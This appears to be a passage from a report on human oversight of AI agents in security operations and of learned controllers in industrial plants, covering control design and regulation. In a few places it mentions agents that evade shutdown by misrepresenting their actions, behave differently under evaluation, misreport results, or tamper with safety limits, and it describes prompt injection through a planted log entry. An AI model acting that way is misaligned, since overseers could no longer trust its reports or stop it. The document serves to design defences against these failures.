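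Graduated autonomy means giving an agent little independence at first and more as evidence accumulates. The company might have its agent only recommend isolations for two months, then let it isolate laptops after approval, and later let it act alone within the envelope. If analysts checked its first 300 recommendations and found no mistakes, the true error rate could still be about 1%, and they would have no evidence about how it handles servers. A new version of the model would have no record. The agencies also warn that agents may behave differently during evaluation, which makes the trial period less informative. They recommend reducing an agent's autonomy after failures, but managers may resist this once they have moved the analysts to other work.

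Rate limits are useful against errors that multiply. The agencies describe agents that repeatedly replan a task and hand it to one another until the system runs short of resources. A rate limit would interrupt that loop, but it would not have helped PocketOS, whose agent did its damage with a single command. Attackers can also set off ten false alarms at the start of an hour to use up the agent's allowance before the real attack begins. This is one reason to let a person raise the limit quickly.

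An emergency stop should not depend on the agent's cooperation. The May guidance mentions agents that misrepresent their actions to avoid being shut down, and even a cooperative agent may have sub-agents that keep running. It is safer to revoke the credentials of the agent and all its sub-agents in the systems they use. Stopping an agent halfway can also leave a security gap, for example if it has disabled an old firewall rule but not yet added the new one. NIST, NSA and CISA advise building ways to block or terminate agents rapidly and running drills. A SOC could find such gaps during these drills.

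Staged rollout would have limited the CrowdStrike failure, and it also applies to changes in an agent's model, instructions and tools. A company could run a new version of the agent on 20 laptops for a day, then on 200, before installing it on all 2,000. If the first 20 all belong to the IT department, the trial may miss a problem with an old program that the accounts department depends on.

### AI systems that check other AI systems

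A second AI system can review actions at the speed at which the first one proposes them. Its value depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Ghanem expresses this with a formula from research on software reliability:

share of decisions with an unnoticed error = average error rate × average miss rate + covariance

The covariance measures how much the two rates rise and fall together. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 alerts, of which 100 are difficult. On the difficult alerts, the agent is wrong 55% of the time and the checker misses 55% of errors. On the other 900, both rates are 5%. Averaged over all 1,000 alerts, each rate is 10%.

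- If their failures were unrelated: 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 10 unnoticed errors
- Difficult alerts: 100 × 0.55 × 0.55 = about 30
- Easy alerts: 900 × 0.05 × 0.05 = about 2
- Actual total: about 33

The checker still catches two-thirds of the agent's errors, but more than three times as many get past it as expected from the 10% figures. Ghanem proposes measuring this by comparing how often a checker misses the agent's own errors with how often it misses errors that testers planted independently. Here the rates are 32.5% and 10%, which gives a ratio of 3.25, whereas a ratio of one would indicate independence.

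Buying the second model from another company may not be enough, because both models may have learned from the same public data. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 programs written by nine language models. At least 62% of the programs were vulnerable, and the models made broadly the same errors. However, Ghanem only hypothesizes that models that write, defend and test software fail together across all three tasks, and nobody has yet measured this directly.

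Simple programs can supply some of the missing independence. Before each isolation, a program can check whether the machine is on the list of excluded systems, and an agent cannot change the result with a persuasive explanation. But the program will miss any server that nobody has put on the list.

Automation can also do well without human review when its results are easy to test. Ghanem describes the final of the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA. The rules prohibited human help. The competing systems found 54 of 63 planted software flaws and produced accepted repairs for 68% of those they found. A program can test whether a repair removes a flaw, but it is often harder to establish whether isolating a laptop was justified.

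Adding agents may not help if each leaves the checking to the others. The May guidance recommends giving agents separate roles with clear boundaries, so a SOC could make one agent responsible for checking every proposed action against the envelope.

The agencies also recommend that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that both the agents and a person approve actions with high stakes. Three agents' approvals may be little more reliable than one if the agents tend to miss the same problems and none of them is specifically assigned to check the exclusion list.

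### Logs that an investigator can use

Human review after the action depends on the log. A usable entry for the SOC agent might contain the following:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Time and identity | 02:03:11, containment agent 2, with its model version |
| Evidence | Both alerts, and the data the agent received from each tool |
| Authority | Envelope version 7, third action this hour |
| Command | Isolate laptop A-114 |
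| Result, as recorded by the isolation tool | Laptop offline at 02:03:13 |
| Earlier state | The settings needed to reconnect it |
| Human involvement | None beforehand; an analyst opened the case at 02:21 |
| Rollback | Reconnected at 03:03 after a clean scan |

The result has to come from the isolation tool because an agent may misreport what happened. The agent's explanation can also go in the log, but investigators should treat it as a lead to check against the other fields. The May guidance recommends keeping agents in an environment where they cannot write to the logs, and holding any request to delete log entries until a person approves it. It also recommends monitoring an agent's internal reasoning, which makes logs even longer. A short entry like the one above, linked to the full record, would keep the logs readable.

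An investigator who reruns a language model to reproduce a mistake may get a different output. Besides randomness in the model, the agencies cite differences in the surrounding text it receives and changes in its environment. For example, a laptop that looked infected on Monday may be clean on Tuesday, so the tools return different results.

One successful replay therefore proves little. If an agent makes a mistake in one of every 20 runs, a single replay has only a 5% chance of reproducing it, and the investigator would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Replay is more useful if the company saves the original inputs and tool responses and feeds those to the model instead of querying the live network. The investigator can then run the case 100 times and report how often the mistake occurs. The company can't replay the case if the vendor has withdrawn the old version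 of the model, so the log must also keep the original output.

Official guidance on this kind of evidence is incomplete. NIST held a workshop on managing AI incidents in May 2026. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) included monitoring, evidence collection and an update of NIST's incident response guidelines in its list of future work.

### How many decisions to check

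Random sampling lets a small team estimate how often an agent is wrong. If 1% of the agent's decisions are wrong, the chance that 300 randomly chosen decisions are all correct is 0.99^300, or about 5%. A team that checks 300 decisions therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake.

The number of checks rises quickly as mistakes become rarer:

- One wrong decision in 100: about 300 checks for a 95% chance
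- One in 1,000: about 3,000
- One in 100,000: about 300,000

At ten minutes each, 300 checks take 50 hours and 3,000 take 500 hours. The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every mistake they see. If they recognise only half, 300 checks have a 78% chance of finding a mistake, and the team needs about 600 checks to bring that chance back to 95%. Reviewers should preferably judge the evidence before they see the agent's verdict, because false reassurance misled many of the analysts in Bono's phishing trial.

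Random checks often miss rare, severe errors. Suppose an agent with wider powers makes 10,000 decisions a month and only 20 of them affect servers. A random sample of 300 has about a 54% chance of missing all 20. Reviewing all 20 would take little more than three hours and would cover every decision that could stop the company's work.

The May guidance prioritises reviews of high-risk incidents, including cases where a guardrail stopped an agent or a person rejected its request. NIST, NSA and CISA also want organisations to define criteria for near-misses, in which an agent nearly broke its controls. A SOC could add every case where the agent reached its hourly limit or rolled back an action.

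Targeted review finds only the kinds of problem that someone thought to look for, so the random sample is still necessary. The sample should also include alerts that the agent closed without acting. A team that reviews only isolations will find healthy laptops that the agent disconnected, but will miss infected laptops that it left connected.

### What the official guidance recommends

The allied and Australian agencies all favour autonomy for limited actions and human approval for consequential ones, but they differ on which actions need approval.

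| Guidance | What agents may do alone | What needs a person's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Australian Cyber Security Centre and partners, May 2026 | Low-risk, non-sensitive tasks | High-impact actions, such as system resets or deleting critical records |
| Australian Signals Directorate, July 2026 | Clearly defined, lower-risk uses at first, and more as assurance improves | High-impact or sensitive actions |
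| Australian Signals Directorate, guide to cyber defence | Narrow, preapproved, reversible actions | High-impact or state-changing actions |

The May guidance is the most cautious. It says organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and puts resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency. A strict reading would rule out an agent that resets equipment every time it detects a possible attack, like the one Le and Stadler tested. The July advice endorses the May guidance but is more positive about security work, where it says agents have the potential to become "a powerful force multiplier for cyber defenders".

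The guide to cyber defence goes furthest, suggesting that AI could run several response playbooks at once at machine speed while people keep oversight of high-impact decisions. However, it also calls for approval of "state-changing" actions, and isolating a laptop changes its state. The most reasonable reading is that a person can give this approval in advance, as the head of the SOC does by signing the envelope. But a stricter reader could conclude that each isolation needs its own approval. The agencies should clarify which they mean, because the two readings lead to very different SOCs.

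NIST's Cyber AI Profile applies the agency's general cybersecurity framework to three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. In the December 2025 draft, Megas and colleagues advise organisations to keep evaluating whether AI defences are mature enough for their needs.

That preliminary draft still appears to be the latest version, though the project's web page is now titled *Cyber SI Profile*. NIST planned to release an initial public draft during 2026, after three working sessions scheduled for April and May in its April slides. According to the slides, NIST was also considering whether to revise or drop the preliminary draft's priority ratings. NIST has said it will strengthen the material on agents, and it is planning a separate set of security controls for agentic systems. Organisations that need rules for agents now will find more detail in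 the May guidance.

### Whether to wait for approval

People who favour prior approval can argue that a manager knows things an agent may not, such as that the finance department closes its books tonight or that the strange traffic comes from a test the company ordered. Attackers can also manipulate an agent through prompt injection, in which they hide instructions in material the agent reads. For example, an attacker could write in a log entry that a server is infected, to make the agent isolate it. A person who checks the server before approving the isolation would stop this attack.

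The case against waiting for human approval is that attacks can move fast. The fastest intruder in CrowdStrike's data reached a second machine in under a minute. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), an assessment by the US Government Accountability Office, describes how attackers are beginning to use AI agents that carry out several stages of an attack with minimal human input. Waiting also helps little if the approver does not look closely, and most of the testers in Anthropic's study let a dangerous command through.

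Whether to act immediately or wait for a manager depends on the circumstances. Suppose an agent reports an intruder on a finance server and a manager needs 15 minutes to reach the correct decision. Waiting adds $100,000 to the expected damage if the report is right, while isolating the server immediately costs $10,000 in lost work if the report is wrong. Immediate isolation therefore has the lower expected cost when the probability of a real intruder is above 10,000 ÷ (10,000 + 100,000), or about 9%. On the last night of the financial year, a wrong isolation might cost $150,000, which would raise the threshold to 60%.

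Nobody knows these figures precisely, but the calculation shows what to find out in advance. It also shows why a faster approver helps. If the duty manager can decide in two minutes instead of 15, the delay does less damage and the case for acting without approval is weaker.

Organisations can reduce the conflict with a temporary measure that does less harm than full isolation. The head of the SOC might authorise software to block new connections from the finance server to other servers for 15 minutes, while staff keep access to their files. The manager then has time to decide without giving the intruder a route to the rest of the network. The block would not stop the intruder from encrypting files on the finance server.

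Where attackers move quickly, an AI agent has little reason to wait for approval before isolating a laptop, since a person has already approved this kind of action and can undo it. Requiring approval each time makes much more sense for deleting data or restoring systems. These actions seldom stop an attack faster than isolation does, so the agent gains little by taking them before someone responds. High-impact but reversible actions, such as disconnecting a whole office, are harder to decide. A company should consider each of them before an attack and write down who may approve it.

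### Tested practices and expert judgement

Automatic checking of commands has the best direct evidence. In Anthropic's study, its classifier blocked far more of the planted dangerous commands than the human testers did. But Anthropic sells the product, and the test involved coding work.

The incidents at PocketOS, DataTalks.Club and CrowdStrike are weaker evidence for separate backups, narrower permissions and staged releases. They show how these practices could have helped, but they come only from organisations where something went wrong.

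The evidence for graduated autonomy, rate limits, separate identities and emergency stops for AI agents comes mainly from expert judgement and experience with ordinary software. The agencies report no measurements of these controls' effects in the May guidance or the two Australian publications. The mathematics behind sampling is sound, but it covers only the chance of finding an error, and a SOC that finds one still has to correct the cause.

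The action envelope as a whole is untested in the same sense. Before giving its agent any power, a company could gather evidence cheaply by recording for two months which laptops the agent would have isolated and comparing the list with what the analysts did. The company would learn how often the limit of ten an hour would have applied and how many healthy laptops would have gone offline, but not how attackers would behave once they knew the limit.

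## Independent safety systems, manual fallback and law in industrial control

A waterworks cannot reverse the flooding of its pump room the way a SOC can reconnect a laptop that an agent isolated by mistake. Industrial plants therefore rely less on correcting actions afterwards and more on separate equipment that stops a process when a measurement crosses a limit. Engineers developed this equipment to deal with stuck valves and human mistakes, but it can also limit the effects of a learned controller's bad decision, as long as the controller cannot interfere with it.

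### From sensor to shutdown

A safety instrumented system (SIS) consists of sensors, a logic solver (a small computer with a fixed program) and final elements, such as valves and circuit breakers, that act on the plant. In the earlier compressor example, the gas overheats when a refrigerant valve closes. The gas normally leaves at 62°C, the operator's alarm sounds at 80°C, the SIS acts at 105°C and the design limit is 120°C. These figures are illustrative.

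1. Three sensors that serve only the SIS measure the gas temperature.
2. The logic solver compares each reading with 105°C and acts when at least two of the three exceed it. One faulty sensor can therefore neither stop the compressor needlessly nor prevent a necessary shutdown.
3. The logic solver cuts the power to the compressor's motor and to a valve that admits gas. A spring closes the valve when the power goes, so a power cut has the same effect as a shutdown command.
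4. The compressor stays off until someone has found the cause and reset the system by hand.

Nobody has to approve the shutdown itself, only the restart.

An SIS also needs time to act. If the gas warms by 4°C a minute, it takes almost four minutes to get from 105°C to 120°C, which is ample time for an SIS that needs seven seconds. Suppose a learned controller closes the refrigerant valve so fast that the gas warms by 60°C a minute. The operator has 40 seconds after the alarm, which is far too little, but the SIS has 15 seconds and still succeeds. At 150°C a minute, the SIS would have six seconds and fail. Engineers who add a learned controller therefore have to work out the fastest change it could cause, which may be much faster than any change an operator would have made. They can also limit that speed physically, for example with a valve that takes at least a minute to close.

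An SIS does nothing most of the time, so its faults can stay hidden. A shut-off valve that has stood open for years, for example, may have seized. If such a fault develops once in 50 years on average and staff test the system every year, the fault stays hidden for an average of about six months. The system is then out of order 0.02 × 0.5 = 1% of the time, so it fails in about one in 100 emergencies. If staff tested it only every five years, it would fail in about one in 20.

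Engineers grade these systems by safety integrity level (SIL). A SIL 1 system fails between one time in 10 and one time in 100 when needed, and a SIL 2 system fails between one time in 100 and one time in 1,000. SIL 3 and SIL 4 are each ten times stricter than the level below.

### Why the AI controller must not share the safety system's parts

A safety instrumented system (SIS) protects against a faulty controller only if the fault leaves the SIS working. A plant can let an AI system read the SIS's measurements, but the AI should not be able to change the shutdown limit, suspend a sensor or reset the SIS after a shutdown. Otherwise, a controller trained to save energy might learn to raise the limit because production then runs more smoothly.

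Independence also makes it possible to approve the safety system. Engineers can fully test a fixed shutdown rule with three inputs and then leave it unchanged for years, but a learned controller may need retraining whenever the plant changes. If both ran in the same program, engineers would have to recheck the shutdown rule after each retraining.

Attackers are another reason to keep safety systems independent. In Booz Allen's tests, a model worked out how to send commands to controllers while the operators' screens showed a normal process. A safety instrumented system (SIS) with its own sensors would still react to the real temperature. But separate hardware is not enough if the SIS is networked to the rest of the plant. In 2017, intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia put malware, later named Triton, on the safety controllers. The intrusion was discovered after those controllers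 had shut the plant down.

### When an operator's response counts as protection

Plants usually have an alarm and an operator as well as an SIS. In a risk assessment, engineers may count the operator's response as a layer of protection of its own, typically on the assumption that it fails one time in 10. They should do so only under certain conditions:

- The fault that creates the hazard does not also disable the alarm.
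- The alarm calls for one specific action, which the operator has practised and has the means to carry out.
- The operator has enough time, which the industry guideline cited by Akintoye and Harrow puts at 20 to 30 minutes or more.
- Staff test the alarm regularly and record how operators respond.

AI can undermine any of these. If the learned controller generates the alarm itself, a controller failure may also disable the alarm. If an operator first has to find out why the controller closed a valve, the action is no longer specific. An AI that recommends the response adds another dependence, because operators may follow a wrong recommendation. An assessment made before the AI was installed may still give the operator full credit, so someone has to check whether the plant can still justify it.

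### The effect of losing one layer

Suppose a hazard that could cause an accident arises 0.1 times a year, or once a decade. The operator fails to stop it one time in 10 and the SIS fails one time in 100. If these failures are independent, engineers can multiply them:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 accidents a year, or one in 10,000 years

If an AI controller acts too fast for the operator, the operator always fails and the risk is ten times higher:

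0.1 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.001 accidents a year, or one in 1,000 years

Nothing in the SIS has changed. To return to the original figure, the plant could install an SIS that fails only one time in 1,000, which usually requires more sensors and valves and more frequent tests.

The AI might also make the hazard rarer. Cutting hazards from 0.1 to 0.01 a year would exactly offset the loss of the operator. A vendor could reasonably make this argument, but it is hard to prove. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.01 a year would take about 300 years of combined operation without a hazard, for example 30 plants running for ten years.

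Multiplying the layers' failure rates gives the wrong answer if the layers share parts. Suppose half of the SIS's failures come from a temperature sensor that also feeds the operator's alarm. Both layers fail when that sensor sticks, so their combined failure rate is about 0.0055 instead of 0.001. Shared software can do more harm. Suppose the SIS runs on the same server as the AI controller, and one in ten of the faults that make the controller misbehave also disables the SIS. The SIS then fails in about 11% of emergencies.

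| Illustrative case | Hazards a year | Both layers fail | Accidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent operator and SIS | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| AI too fast for the operator | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Alarm and SIS share a sensor | 0.1 | 0.0055 | 0.00055 |
| AI and SIS share software | 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.0011 |
| AI too fast, and shares software with the SIS | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.011 |

The last case is more than 100 times as dangerous as the first, although the plant still has an alarm, an operator and an SIS.

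The risk is greater if the AI controller, the alarm and the SIS all depend on one sensor, which sticks at 62°C once in 50 years. The controller receives a normal reading and keeps the refrigerant valve almost closed to save energy. The gas overheats, but the alarm and the SIS receive the same reading and do not react. Every such fault therefore causes an accident, which amounts to 0.02 accidents a year from this fault alone, 200 times the original figure.

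### How runtime assurance works

An SIS is a blunt instrument, because it usually stops production. Runtime assurance is a way of intervening earlier and keeping the plant running. It combines an advanced controller that nobody can fully verify with a monitor and a simple controller that engineers can. For a storage tank, it might work like this:

1. Engineers define a safe region, such as any level below 397 centimetres in a tank that overflows at 400.
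2. Every minute, the advanced controller proposes a setting for the inlet valve.
3. The monitor predicts the highest level the tank could reach if the valve had that setting for one minute and the simple controller then closed it.
4. If the prediction is 397 centimetres or lower, the proposal goes ahead.
5. Otherwise the simple controller takes over at once and closes the valve.
6. The advanced controller gets control back only when the level has fallen well below the limit, and preferably after an operator has agreed.

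The third step is the most important because a monitor that checked only whether the tank was safe now would allow the valve to stay open at 396 centimetres, when it was already too late to close it. The monitor has to confirm that the simple controller could still keep the tank safe a minute later. The operator has no part in the fast decision but decides whether to trust the advanced controller again, and has time to think about it.

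The US Air Force has used the same principle in F-16 fighters since late 2014. Software predicts the path the aircraft would take in an automatic pull-up, and takes control just before it would be too late to avoid the ground. Google's data centres use a simpler version, with fixed limits on the AI's instructions.

### A test on paper, and what a wrong model does to it

Suppose the tank's outlet is shut and the level rises by 6 centimetres a minute when the inlet valve is fully open. The valve takes two minutes to close, and the level rises another 6 centimetres in that time. A faulty learned controller keeps commanding the valve to open fully.

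| Minute | Level (cm) | Predicted highest level (cm) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 370 | 382 | Allow |
| 1 | 376 | 388 | Allow |
| 2 | 382 | 394 | Allow |
| 3 | 388 | 400 | Simple controller closes the valve |
| 5 | 394 | – | Valve closed |

The level peaks at 394 centimetres. With these figures, the tank cannot overflow from any starting level at which the monitor takes over in time, whatever the advanced controller proposes, and nobody needs to know how that controller works to establish this.

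But the guarantee depends on the monitor's model of the tank. Suppose the plant replaces a pump, so that the level now rises by 9 centimetres a minute, and nobody updates the monitor. If the level starts at 370 centimetres, it reaches 388 after two minutes, the simple controller takes over, and the level peaks at 397. The safety margin absorbs the error. If the level starts at 367, it reaches 385 after two minutes. The monitor predicts 397 and allows one more minute, but the level peaks at 403 and the tank overflows, even though it started lower. An engineer who ran only the first test would conclude that the monitor still worked.

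A sticky valve causes trouble even with the old pump. If the valve takes six minutes to close instead of two, and starts closing when the tank level is 388 centimetres, the level rises another 18 centimetres to 406.

Engineers can reduce this dependence by having the monitor compare its predictions with measurements. With the new pump, the level rises by 9 centimetres in the first minute instead of the expected 6. If the monitor handed over control because of that mismatch, the tank would peak at 388 from the first starting level. A larger margin would also help, but would leave less of the tank usable. Complicated processes are harder to predict than a tank, and even Le and Stadler's small replica of an industrial site behaved differently from their simulation of it.

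The monitor also protects only against the dangers its designers specified. A learned controller could keep the tank at a safe level while opening and closing the valve so often that it wears out. The SIS therefore has to stay in place behind the monitor, with its own sensors.

### When stopping is dangerous

All these arrangements depend on the process having a safe state. For a compressor, that state is "off". A nuclear reactor still produces several per cent of its full-power heat immediately after shutdown, so its safe state requires working cooling. Switching off everything in a chemical reactor whose contents release heat would also stop the cooling and the stirrer, and the temperature could rise uncontrollably. If a waterworks stops its pumps, the pressure in the pipes falls, polluted groundwater can seep in through leaks, and the fire brigade has no water.

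Stopping can also move the danger elsewhere. In the Iberian blackout, generators that disconnected because of high voltage raised the voltage further for those still connected.

Restarting has its own risks. The 2005 explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, which killed 15 people, happened while staff were restarting a unit. If each shutdown and restart has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a serious accident, an oversensitive monitor that stops the plant needlessly 20 times a year adds 0.0002 accidents a year, twice the rate of the original plant in the risk table. A stricter limit on AI can therefore make a plant more dangerous if it triggers shutdowns often enough.

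In such processes, the AI and the plant should have separate emergency stops. Switching off the learned controller and handing the process to a conventional one is often the safest first step. If that fails, the plant may need a sequence of steps, such as cutting the feed while cooling continues, and the right sequence may differ between start-up and normal production. Sharma and Pursiainen want people to approve the restoration of service after a failure, because a mistake at that stage can cause major harm and there is usually more time.

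### The joint guidance of December 2025

The most comprehensive official advice on AI in industrial plants is the voluntary December 2025 guidance by the Australian Cyber Security Centre, CISA and their partners. BP, Cisco, Darktrace, Fortinet, Nozomi Networks, Palo Alto Networks and some Australian infrastructure operators contributed to it.

The agencies advise plants to limit AI's active control of equipment when no human is in the loop, because of safety and delays, but they do not forbid it. Where AI changes control logic, they recommend adding points where a person can intervene, triggered by safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the plant's state.

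They also want owners to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, and to have a failsafe that hands the process to conventional automation or manual control. The guidance gives no figures, so each plant has to choose its own thresholds. The tank's owner might switch off the learned controller whenever the level differs from the prediction by more than 2 centimetres in a minute, which would have caught the new pump.

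The agencies prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI system, with one-way transfers to business networks and no permanent connection back in. An intruder who takes over the AI system then has no route to the controllers. This works well for a model that forecasts maintenance needs, but a model that adjusts valves has to send its output back to the plant. A plant that follows the advice strictly must either run such a model inside the control network or have a person enter its recommendations.

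The agencies warn most firmly about large language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT because a model can invent plausible but false information. Siddique cites an evaluation of a related task that supports their caution. Four leading language models drafted hazard studies, the analyses engineers use to decide which shutdowns a plant needs, and only 19% to 37% of the scenarios made sense. Newer models may do better, but if a study misses a hazard, engineers may not design a shutdown for it.

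### Manual fallback and its price

A plant that turns off its AI needs something else to run the process. Conventional automation is the natural first fallback, but it may not cope with the conditions the AI leaves behind. For example, a learned controller that saves energy by running close to a limit could hand over the process in a state the old controller was never tuned for. Engineers should therefore test the handover from the most extreme conditions the AI may create. Sharma and Pursiainen point to ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 technical specification that covers this transfer of control.

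If conventional automation also fails, people have to run the plant by hand. The December guidance warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills for this, as Bainbridge predicted for automation in general. It recommends training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as vibration, voltage and their own senses. At the waterworks, an operator could walk to the tank and read a mechanical gauge, which an intruder cannot change from the office network.

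Drills take staff time. If five crews of four people each practise for four hours every three months, the plant spends 320 working hours a year, about a fifth of a full-time job. Practising on the live process also makes production less efficient. The companies behind the Japanese distillation column reported that learned control used 40% less steam than manual control. If such a column ran by hand for one eight-hour shift a month, its yearly steam use would rise by about 0.7%, and each of the five crews would get a turn roughly every five months.

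Live drills of manual operation can cause accidents, and some processes cannot run by hand at all. A simulator avoids the danger but, like any plant model, can differ from the real plant. Staffing may be a bigger obstacle. If eight pumping stations each need someone at the valves and the night shift has two people, the plant has no manual fallback at night, even if its written procedures include one. A night drill would quickly reveal the shortage.

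### Functional-safety standards

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment such as an SIS working correctly. Its basic standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The second edition dates from 2010, before learned models were common in plants.

A third edition is being prepared, and its scope includes AI, human factors and security, according to the IEC. On 29 May 2026 the IEC registered the final text of part 2 for formal approval, while the 2010 edition was still in force. The new edition sorts AI into technology classes. Broadly, engineers can develop and check class I software with existing safety methods, while class II needs additional ones. In a 2025 draft from the British standards body BSI, the standard applies to class I, and to class II only in combination with a separate document, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

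That document is also unfinished. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, part 1 will set requirements for AI inside safety functions, for conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and for AI that helps design safety functions. The comment period on a draft of part 3, which contains examples, closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC. Until these parts appear, engineers can use ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report that covers the same three uses but offers guidance instead of requirements.

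Today, a plant can justify the safety of using AI much more easily if it keeps the AI out of the safety instrumented system (SIS). Engineers can then certify a conventional shutdown system by established methods and treat the AI controller as one more component that might fail. A learned model inside the SIS would have to meet requirements that are still being written.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

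The EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risks. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, systems classed as high-risk must be designed so that people can effectively oversee them during use. The provider, usually the developer, must build in oversight measures or identify measures for the organisation that uses the system. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for faults, stay aware of automation bias and override its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to "a halt in a safe state".

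That last phrase suits industrial control because it rules out a button that merely cuts the power to a reactor's cooling. Article 14 does not require a human to approve each action, and it sets no response time. Its oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. Sharma and Pursiainen conclude that the Act allows fully automated operation with, where appropriate, built-in limits that the system cannot override. A button that an operator could never press in time would hardly be effective oversight, so a fast controller would presumably need such limits as well.

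These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the current dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include critical infrastructure
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU product laws in Annex I

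By October 2026 only one of the supporting standards had appeared, on quality management.

### Which plants and systems the duty covers

Annex III covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), the duty applies only when a member state has formally designated the operator as a critical entity. Most chemical plants are outside this list, although product law may cover some of their equipment. The July amendment moved machinery out of the Act's full high-risk regime, and equivalent requirements are to follow under the machinery regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*).

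The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives examples of where the line falls:

| AI system | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Pressure sensor in a drinking-water network | Yes |
| Prediction of sewage overflows that affect drinking water | Yes |
| Detection of grid anomalies to support decisions on load or shutdown | Yes |
| Warning to grid operators of a likely outage | No |
| Maintenance forecasts for a gas pipeline with independent safety systems | No |
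| Cybersecurity monitoring of grid networks | No |

The third and fourth examples are hard to tell apart. Both detect anomalies and inform an operator, and a grid company could easily describe the same product as either one.

A learned controller that runs the process is harder still to classify. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* defines a safety component as one that protects the infrastructure but is not necessary for it to function. A controller that adjusts pumps to save energy has the opposite role. The draft guidelines exclude systems that only optimise performance, and also take into account whether a backup system could prevent the harm. A good SIS could therefore help take the AI controller outside Article 14, which is reasonable if the SIS is truly independent but much less so if the two share a sensor.

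The amendment may bring such controllers back into scope. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of optimisation or automation, but includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. The Commission wrote its draft guidelines before the amendment became law, so plant owners should not rely on the examples alone.

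The gap is clearer for security tools. The draft guidelines exclude AI used solely for cybersecurity, on the ground that it has no direct safety role. Yet an agent that isolates a workstation during an attack can leave operators in the control room unable to monitor the tank. The agent's owner may have no duty under Article 14 to provide a stop button, and would then have to rely on an action envelope that excludes the plant's machines.
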